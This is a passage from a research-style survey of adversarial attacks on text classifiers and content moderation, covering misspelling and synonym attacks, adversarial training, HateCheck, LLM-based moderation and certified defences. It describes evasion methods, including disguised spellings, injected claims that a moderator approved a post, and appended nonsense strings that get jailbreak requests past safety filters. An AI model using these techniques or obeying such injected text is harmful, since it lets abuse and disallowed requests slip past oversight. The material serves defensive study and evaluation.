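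The difference comes from how the models handle unfamiliar words. The simpler model replaces every word it doesn't know with the same "unknown" marker, so misspelling "beautiful" usually just removes the word. BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments. Different misspellings produce different fragments, so an attacker has many more inputs to try.

Pruthi and colleagues put a spelling-correction model in front of the classifier. The correction model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A neural network then uses the surrounding words as context to predict each intended word. The researchers trained the network on reviews they had misspelled at random.

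The corrector knew only 10,000 words, so it also needed a rule for words it couldn't identify. Pruthi and colleagues compared three.

| Rule for unidentified words | Words wrong after correction | Distinct outputs per 100 misspellings | BERT's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the word as it is | 10.2% | 30.3 | 68.0% |
| Use a second corrector with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7 | 73.0% |
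| Replace it with the neutral word "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 75.0% |

The most accurate corrector did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity (third column). They apply every permitted misspelling to a word in a sentence and count the different outputs the corrector produces. Replacing unidentified words with "a" loses information, but it leaves an attacker with the fewest different inputs to send to the classifier.

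This defence lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews by two points, to 88.3%. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, accuracy fell five points because the corrector changed names that were already spelled correctly. Training BERT on misspelled reviews instead was much less effective, giving 47.0% accuracy under attack. BERT had learned to handle the misspellings in its training data but not misspellings of other words.

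### Giving similar words one code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) let the attacker put a typo in every word, while Pruthi and colleagues had allowed only one or two per sentence. Both studies required each word's first and last letters to stay the same. Under the looser rule, BERT averaged 6.6% accuracy over six language tasks, and 35.3% with the spelling corrector.

A spelling corrector has to guess the intended word, and any wrong guess becomes the classifier's input. Jones and colleagues avoid guessing by giving the same code to words that typos could make hard to tell apart. They train and run the classifier only on these codes.

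For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". If all three words share a code, no permitted typo of any of them can change the classifier's input. But the classifier then can't distinguish "at" from "about", which are both common words. The alternative is to group "abet" with "at" and give "about" its own code. When a typo could come from either group, it gets the code of the more common word, so "abot" counts as "about". Only typos of "abet", a rare word, can now lead to more than one code.

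Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity, and choose the groups to maximise a weighted sum:

Φ = γ · Fidelity + (1 − γ) · Stability

Stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Here ρ(w) is how common the word w is, and |B(w)| is the number of codes its typos can map to. Fidelity falls when several common words share a code. The weight γ was 0.3 in the main experiments. A program starts with each of 100,000 words in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that raises Φ the most, until no merger raises it.

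Codes also make it possible to check every attack. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings, far too many to run through BERT in a normal evaluation. After encoding, most sentences in the two tasks with the most and least stable codes had fewer than nine versions. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on all of them and calculate the exact worst case, an average accuracy of 71.3%. Certified training aims for the same kind of guarantee. The 35.3% for the spelling corrector comes from a limited search, so its true worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

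The encoding lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 10.1 points, from 86.2% to 76.1%. If all errors are equally bad, these figures imply that the encoding is better than plain BERT only when attackers have altered more than about 13.5% of inputs. A filter that receives mostly spam might exceed that share, but a service with few attackers would not.

The guarantee also covers only the permitted typos, which don't include a changed first letter or two edits to the same word. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to synonyms but would be harder to apply to inserted sentences. Padding of the kind Lowd and Meek studied would therefore still be a problem.

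### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the classifier. Its standard formula comes from research on images, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of numbers inside the model f that training adjusts. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E takes the average over the training data. The inner part, max, is an attack. It looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the answer as wrong as possible. The outer part, min, adjusts θ to reduce the error on those changed inputs. Training alternates between the two.

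The expression x + δ has no obvious meaning if x is a word. A neural classifier turns every word into a vector, a long list of numbers that can change by any amount, and *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) had already proposed adding δ to that vector. The changed vector usually matches no real word, so the imaginary attacker can do things that no spammer can, and the defender doesn't need a list of synonyms or misspellings.

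Finding a harmful δ takes several steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network. The standard method makes K such passes to build the attack before it updates the model. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses each pass for both the attack and the model update. It starts from a small random δ. Each pass produces one gradient that shows how to make δ more harmful and another that shows how to improve the model. FreeLB applies the first immediately and saves the second. After K passes, it updates the model with the average of the saved gradients, so the model learns from every stage of the attack.

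Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, to improve ordinary accuracy rather than security. It raised BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Adversarial training on images usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and has done so by as much as 15 points. The BERT scores did not measure whether FreeLB also protected text classifiers against real word changes.

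### Eleven defences under the same rules

Researchers had tested their defences against different attacks with different limits, so the results were not comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences, including their own, under the same rules. They used BERT to classify news items by topic and film reviews as positive or negative. Three published attack programs could change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a review, choosing from at most 50 substitutes per word. The rules also limited the number of queries and required the altered text to score as similar to the original on an automatic measure. Defenders could not see the attackers' synonym lists.

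The table gives some of the results for TextFooler, one of the attack programs. Each figure is the percentage of texts the model classified correctly.

| Defence | News, ordinary | News, attacked | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| Training on blends of each word's synonyms (ASCC) | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
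| Averaging over random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| Averaging over randomly hidden words (RanMASK) | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB. They removed the limit ε, which in earlier work had been so small that models trained only on mild changes, and ran the attack for more steps. FreeLB++ did best on both tasks and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. The largest losses of ordinary accuracy in the study were 2.8 points on news and 4.3 on reviews. These losses were much smaller than those from robust encodings, but the defences in the study gave much weaker guarantees or none.

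Even so, a model trained with FreeLB++ got about half of the attacked texts wrong. The attack programs were also general-purpose, not designed to beat these particular defences. An adaptive attacker could use the same programs or better ones, so the models' true accuracy under attack can only be the same or lower.

Li and colleagues also found a testing error similar to the one behind the broken image defences of 2018. SAFER makes many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the model's answers. When they switched from averaging the scores to taking a majority vote, accuracy on attacked news items rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. The attack programs look for words whose replacement slightly lowers the score for the correct label. Replacing one word hardly changes the vote, so the programs could not tell which replacements helped and stopped searching. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers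 average the scores when they test such defences. A service that uses voting may still gain some protection, but only until attackers switch to methods that don't need scores.

### Why protection against one change often fails on another

Several of these defences rely on a list of synonyms, and earlier studies had often given the defender the same list as the attacker. Li and colleagues tested three such defences with the attacker's list and with a different one. With the attacker's list, the defences classified 46.6%, 44.9% and 39.0% of attacked news items correctly. With the different list, the figures fell to 31.8%, 28.7% and 28.2%. BERT with no defence classified 19.1% correctly, so using a different list removed more than half of each defence's benefit, even though the two lists overlapped heavily. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list were also in the attackers' list, and 73%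 of the defenders' synonyms for those words matched the attackers' synonyms.

FreeLB++ needs no synonym list, but its advantage also depended on the attack. Against TextFooler, it raised accuracy on news items to 51.5%, from 31.6% with the original FreeLB. Against a program that uses a language model to choose substitutes, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB, with 41.8% accuracy compared with 43.9%, while hiding random words achieved 49.5%.

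One reason is that training examples cover very little of what an attacker can do. Jones and colleagues also tried adding four randomly misspelled copies of each text to BERT's training data, and the model averaged 12.2% accuracy under attack. A four-word sentence has more than 400 million permitted misspellings, and the number grows exponentially with length, so four copies are a tiny sample.

Attacks also change the input in different ways, so a model that has learned to ignore one kind of change won't necessarily ignore the others. A synonym swap replaces one familiar word with another, while a typo can break a word into fragments that the model has rarely seen. Padding keeps the suspicious words and adds others that make the text look legitimate.

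The defences also differ in how much a defender must know about attacks in advance. Adding attacked texts to the training data requires the attack program. Robust encodings require only a description of the permitted changes, and training on altered word vectors requires neither. Some defences can therefore be built before the attacks, but all of these needed attacks or an exhaustive check to show how well they worked.

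### Have larger models solved it?

Size alone has not reliably made classifiers robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adapted models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to six classification tasks. They then attacked the models by adding short strings to the end of each text. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

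Larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training but needed more computing power for the same gain. At every size tested, attackers benefited more than defenders if both doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually overtake attackers.

Studies from 2026 also gave mixed results. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, three older types of text-message filter fell below 20% accuracy under every attack, while BERT held up much better against changes that a reader could see. *Beyond Surface Cues* tested a detector of AI-written Korean essays built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which was excellent on clean text but little better than guessing once the typo rate passed 3%. A detector based on linguistic features lost accuracy more gradually and overtook it at a typo rate of about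 4%.

General-purpose assistants can also act as classifiers. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced. The tested models were up to 95% accurate, but rewording, hidden instructions and changes of language still caused errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every phishing email in Bangla but wrongly flagged 30.6% of legitimate ones, compared with 2.4% in English.

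## Content moderation against people who evade it, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that rated how "toxic" a comment was. Jigsaw had collected millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and trained a model to predict the ratings. The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag comments for its human moderators.

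Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective the same month in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine insults from Perspective's website and made small changes to the rude words, such as swapping two letters or inserting a dot. The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%, although the insults were still readable. A change that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so people could share a list of spellings instead of testing each message.

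Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving high toxicity scores to negated insults. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the insults, the average score only fell to 76%. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, compared with 89% for "It's stupid and wrong." Both errors occurred because the model reacted more to particular words than to the meaning of the sentence.

A test on nine chosen phrases can show that a filter fails, but not how often. Hosseini and colleagues suggested training the filter on altered words, correcting spelling before filtering, and temporarily blocking users whose comments are repeatedly rejected. They doubted that training could cover every variant of every word, and warned that spelling correction might cause more false alarms.

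### What Jigsaw changed

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that, unlike BERT, does not depend on a fixed list of word fragments. It reads bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters. At each position it processes blocks of one to four bytes and learns how much weight to give each block size.

To test the new model, Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a". All four models they compared got worse with more replacements, but the new one did best at every level. Training it on comments with 30% of the letters replaced brought its score back to the original 86.0%, which is the chance that it rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Another model, which had a fixed vocabulary, ended 2.1 points below its original score.

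Lees and colleagues caution that their random substitutions don't represent what evaders do. A person would disguise only the word that matters. The new model went into service in December 2021 only for ten new languages, so English, which Hosseini and colleagues had tested, kept its older model at first. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found "troubling shortcomings" after the update.

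Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers customers no direct help moving to another one.

Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. This makes attacks from different years hard to compare, since a disguised insult may score lower only because the new version scores everything lower. Nobody will be able to repeat the old tests after the closure.

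### Hiring people to fool the model

A program that swaps letters produces only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. To find others, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) hired people in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the model labelled safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the model and asked workers to fool both the new version and the original. The share of messages that got through fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third.

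Dinan and colleagues also asked workers to write the same number of offensive messages without trying to fool a model. The table shows how much each kind of training data helped. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no model to beat | Messages written to fool a model |
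|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Plus messages written with no model to beat | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Plus messages written to fool a model | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original model scored zero because the researchers kept only messages that it had missed. Training on messages written to fool a model was much better preparation for other such messages than training on messages written without that goal. The messages written to fool a model were also subtler. In samples of 100, none contained profanity, compared with 13% of the other messages, and about twice as many used negation.

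On Wikipedia comments, this training lowered the share of flags that were correct from 85% to 71%, while raising the share of offensive comments caught only from 82% to 86%. The workers could not have exposed the increase in wrong flags, because their task was to get offensive messages past the classifier.

The improvement also depended on what attackers could do. Workers earned up to five points per session for fooling the model, and their average had fallen from 4.56 to 1.6 over three rounds. Dinan and colleagues then showed them part of a friendly chat and asked for an offensive reply, and the average rose to 2.89. One worker answered someone with a job at a gas station, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station", which is rude only to someone who has read the previous message. A model that also read the conversation had an F1 score of 66.4 on such replies, compared with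 59.0 for one that did not.

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators tried to make a model miss hate or flag something harmless. They wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds. From the second round, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct answer, for example by replacing an ethnic group with "the local council". The starting model was trained on 468,928 entries from eleven public datasets, yet it misclassified more than half of what the annotators wrote.

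| Round | All entries misjudged | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

After the second round, the model missed slightly more hate, and the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. The extra misses don't show that retraining had stopped working, since the annotators were getting better at the task and, from the third round, based their entries on real hateful posts. On a fixed set of entries from the fourth round, the average F1 score rose from 60.9 for the starting model to 76.0 for the final one.

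Some of the early progress was illusory because annotators who found a sentence pattern that fooled the model would reuse it and change only the group it named, which made those entries easy for the next model to learn. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. They also found that the model performed substantially worse on entries by annotators whose writing was not in the training data. It had partly learned the habits of particular attackers, much as earlier defences had learned particular synonym lists.

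### HateCheck and the errors attackers don't look for

An overall error rate doesn't show what a model gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests that each check one named ability. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them. At least four of five annotators had to agree with each sentence's label, and 3,728 sentences remained after the checks.

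The table shows some of Perspective's results from December 2020.

| What the sentences contain | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A direct threat against a group | 100% |
| Hate with two adjacent letters swapped | 88.7% |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | 68.2% |
| A slur that members of the group use harmlessly among themselves | 28.4% |
| A quotation of hate that the writer condemns | 15.6% |
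| A hateful statement that the writer negates, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% |

Perspective classified 76.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with the 69% that a filter would have got right by flagging everything, since that share of the sentences was hateful. It classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences and 48.2% of the harmless ones correctly.

Perspective was much better at recognising misspelled abuse than in 2017 but still failed on negation. The comparison is rough, because Röttger and colleagues used different sentences and a different Perspective score, the one for identity attacks. Still, the remaining weakness mostly harmed people who were not trying to evade moderation.

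Someone who wants to post abuse has no reason to look for false positives. Röttger and colleagues learned about some of them by interviewing people whose work involves moderation. Several complained that filters catch people who quote abuse to object to it. This is evidence that researchers can discover weaknesses of this kind without attacks.

Vidgen and colleagues' models improved from 60% on HateCheck in the first round to 95% in the fourth. Part of that gain may have come from the guidance given to annotators, which covered weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses tested. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and has different spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, where Latin-script tricks don't carry over. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) still used the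 original HateCheck to assess moderation by language models, which could have seen its sentences in training by then.

### Models that read the rules

A traditional moderation classifier learns a platform's policy only from thousands of posts that people have labelled, so when the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes giving the written policy directly to GPT-4 instead. Staff compared the model's decisions with human ones, asked it to explain any disagreement, and clarified the policy until the decisions matched. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then trained a smaller, cheaper model on GPT-4's decisions to do the routine work.

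OpenAI said using GPT-4 for content moderation cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. Semafor reported that the system did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use with their own policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's moderators write the rule, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning for each post. If cheaters adopt a new code word, the moderators can add it to the rule the same day.

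OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model. Reasoning about every post is also slow and expensive. For its own products, the company runs small classifiers first in some areas and sends only what they flag to a reasoning model. It sets the small classifiers to catch as much as possible, but content that evades them never reaches the more capable model.

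Giving a model the policy also creates a new weakness. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the model's input as

q = concat(I, P, C)

where I is the task instruction, P the policy and C the content to judge. The model estimates the probability that C violates P. All three arrive as one stretch of text, and the person under judgement wrote C. They could add a sentence claiming that a moderator has already approved the post. Perspective could misread a post, but it had no ability to follow instructions in one. In the phishing tests described earlier, hidden instructions caused errors in language models that were acting as filters.

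Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt can't guarantee anything, partly because of prompt injection and partly because the developer's instructions to the model override the moderator's prompt if the two conflict. They add that some moderators may keep their prompts secret for fear that publishing them would make evasion easier. Users then can't see the exact rules the model applies to them.

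Decisions can also change when only the wording of the policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing past cases with their labels and letting those that closely resemble a new post vote on it. Moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. No language model takes part in the vote, so a post can't influence it by persuading a model. But the system first has to convert the post into a structured description, which an evader could try to distort. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to quote the exact policy lines behind each decision. Software can easily check that the lines exist, but the models chose them after deciding, so the quotations don't prove that those lines were the reason.

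### Whose harmless posts get flagged

Early versions of Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that mentioned such identities were toxic, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw published this failure and later held a public competition to reduce it. In the HateCheck tests in December 2020, Perspective was right on 84% of neutral statements that named a group, but on only 54% of positive ones such as "I love [group]".

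Dialect causes similar errors. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, a pattern Sap and colleagues documented in academic classifiers in 2019. Perspective has also missed abuse in other languages, scoring one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw has not published details of who labelled its data or which texts they read, so outsiders can't tell whether the dialect errors come from the labellers, their instructions or the texts.

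Defences against coded spelling may make this worse. Written dialect often departs from standard spelling, and a filter that treats unusual spelling as a disguise will flag people who are writing normally.

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 5% of a site's users write in a dialect for which the filter wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts, while the rate for everyone else is 0.3%. The overall rate is just under 0.5%, but over 50 harmless posts, a user who writes in the dialect has about an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 14% for other users.

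Language models don't automatically solve this. Hartmann and colleagues point out that AI developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. This removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English, which leaves the resulting models worse at understanding it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) tests the models in multiple languages, but only as chatbots, so it doesn't directly measure how well they apply a policy in each language.

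### Accounts, appeals and human reviewers

Blocking users after repeated failures, as Hosseini and colleagues suggested, limits how many spellings an evader can try, but it also multiplies the effect of false positives. Suppose the site in the previous example suspends anyone who has at least three out of 50 posts flagged. If the errors are independent, a user who posts nothing harmful has about a 32% chance of suspension if they write in the dialect, and about a one in 2,000 chance otherwise. A 13-fold difference in false positive rates thus becomes a more than 600-fold difference in the risk of suspension. A site that uses such limits therefore needs to know its false positive rate for each group of users, and to remove a flag from someone's record when it turns out to be wrong.

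Account history can help with judging posts that are ambiguous on their own. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. This might help a model tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. But users write their own biographies and posts, so evaders also get more places to put text that the model will read. Hartmann and colleagues want moderation tools to consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before, and acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about vulnerable people.

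Neumann and colleagues argue that models should only assist human moderators, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision and users need someone to appeal to. Large platforms are moving the other way. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI was doing half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Citing the Financial Times, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90%, though people usually handle appeals.

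RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta has switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. With fewer moderators, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train on, which could make it harder to catch new codes that users invent.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often removed posts it should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said it handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Some teams had lost half their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

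Both accounts could be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse in less common languages. Meta's figures are also relative, and its statement doesn't give the human error rate. If human reviewers made 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions, the AI would make 8.7. The statement also doesn't separate deliberate evasion from ordinary violations. Coded spelling is especially hard to count, because a post that fools both the AI and the people who check its work is recorded as a correct decision.

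## Defences that come with a proof, and proofs of what filters cannot do, 2019 to 2026

HateCheck scores and the results for word-swap defences describe how a system did on texts that someone tried. A certificate also covers texts that nobody has tried. It is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a model's decision on a given input. If S(x) is the set of texts an attacker could make from x, the proof establishes that

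f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

where f is the model. Nothing in this statement depends on how the attacker finds x′, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Jones and colleagues proved such statements by running their classifier on every version of a sentence, which was possible because their word codes left so few versions. Without codes, a typical film review has about 10^31 versions if an attacker can swap each word for a few similar ones, so researchers need a way to prove a statement about all the versions without running the model on each.

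### Passing intervals through a network

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used interval bound propagation, a method from image research that tracks the lowest and highest value each number inside the network could take. They had first considered treating all similar words as a single word, but chains of similar words linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

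Suppose a tiny model represents each word as two numbers, adds up each number across the review to get totals a and b, and computes the score 2a − b + 2. It classifies the review as positive if the score is above zero. The review is "good film", and the attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "decent", and "film" with "movie".

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1 |
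| fine | 2 | 2 |
| decent | 1 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 1 |
| movie | 1 | 1 |

Whichever permitted swaps the attacker makes, the first word contributes between 1 and 3 to a and between 0 and 2 to b. The second word contributes between 0 and 1 to a and exactly 1 to b. So a lies between 1 and 4, and b between 1 and 3. The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2·1 − 3 + 2 = 1. This is above zero, so no permitted swap can make the review negative.

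The same step works for any layer that computes w·z + c from inputs z, with each input between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. The output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = w·(ℓ + u)/2 + c

r = |w|·(u − ℓ)/2

In the example, μ is 5 and r is 4, so the score lies between 1 and 9. In a larger network, each layer's output intervals become the next layer's input intervals, until the last layer gives an interval for the answer.

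The method is conservative. The lowest score among the six versions is actually 3, because no word has both the 1 of "decent" and the 2 of "fine". If the model computed 2a − b instead, the lower bound would be −1 and the certificate would fail, even though all six versions would still score above zero. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

This slack builds up from layer to layer, and for a normally trained network the intervals become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep them narrow, by minimising

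(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max

where L is the ordinary error, L_max is the highest error the intervals allow, and κ sets the balance. The table shows results for a small network on 1,000 film reviews. The attack program searched for harmful combinations of permitted swaps.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Adding randomly swapped copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
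| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure lies between the two columns. A better attack on the certified model could lower its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, provided it kept to the permitted swaps. For the model trained on swapped copies, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Making the model certifiable lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%.

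*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, also from 2019, applied intervals to character changes as well as synonym substitutions. Neither method carried over to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval methods for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, get tighter bounds by limiting both how fast the output changes and how fast that rate changes. Their certified accuracy reached 90.7% on one dataset, but they too worked only with small networks of types that predate BERT.

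### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth by ignoring what happens inside the model. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a defence of this kind, gives each word a list of up to 100 related words. To classify a text, it makes many copies, replaces every word in each copy with a random choice from its list, and takes a vote over the model's answers.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between lists. Suppose "good" and "fine" have lists of equal length with 90% of their words in common. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", nine in ten random copies are ones that the original text could equally have produced, so the swap can change at most 10% of the vote. For several swaps the overlaps multiply. If o₁ to o_k are the overlaps for k swapped words, the attacker can change at most a share

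q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_k

of the vote. In the worst case, all of that share moves from the winning label to the runner-up. The decision is safe if the winner's lead is more than 2q.

Suppose the classifier labels 92% of the copies positive and 8% negative, a lead of 84 points. With five swaps at 90% overlap, q is 41%, so the worst case is a vote of 51 to 49, which is still positive. With six swaps, q is 47% and the worst case is 45 to 55, so there is no certificate.

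Ye and colleagues nevertheless certify many reviews against an attacker who may swap every word. This is possible because words in a small cluster of synonyms all have the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't change the random copies and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Undefended BERT classified 91% of film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one attack. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Because nobody can run every possible copy, the program estimates the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

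Li and colleagues measured a much lower 39.5% for this defence, but the certificate applies only to swaps on the defender's list and to decisions made by vote, so the two results don't conflict.

Longer lists protect against more swaps but make the copies harder to understand. With a smaller model, certified accuracy was 66% for lists of 20 words, 81% for lists of 100, and 65% for lists of 1,000. It fell at 1,000 words because accuracy on ordinary reviews had dropped to 68%.

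Later work extended certification to more kinds of changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random instead of replacing them, and certifies against any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a chosen number of edits. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so *CluCERT* (2025) can apply it to large language models, but running such a model so many times takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses about 2,000 runs per input as its baseline for smoothing, which would mean two billion runs for a service with a million requests. It proposes a substitute that needs less computation but sometimes approves an input the full method would not certify.

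A proof can also be wrong. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random parts of a prompt and take a vote on whether to refuse it. Let ρ be the chance that the hidden parts include everything the attacker changed. Their theorem certifies a decision if the winning side's lead exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ. When ρ is one half, the theorem certifies any majority, while the proof requires an impossible lead of more than 100 percentage points. The paper's certified figures are therefore unsupported, although the measured attack success rates may still be accurate.

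### Erasing words and checking again

Synonym lists are of little use against jailbreaks because the user can add any text. Automated attacks of the time appended seemingly nonsensical strings to requests that the assistant would otherwise refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) designed a certificate for this one kind of addition in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

The erase-and-check method needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the service rejects the prompt. Suppose the school library's filter flags "Write my book report", and a pupil sends "Write my book report lamp seven quietly". Erasing the last three words recovers the original request,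 which the filter flags. The added words don't prevent rejection as long as they total no more than d tokens.

This makes the certified accuracy easy to measure without running an attack, because it is at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts. A filter built on Meta's Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and one built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, recognised all 120 in its test. When the DistilBERT filter was used without erasing, an automated attack cut its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

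The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt of 40 tokens and a limit of 20.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

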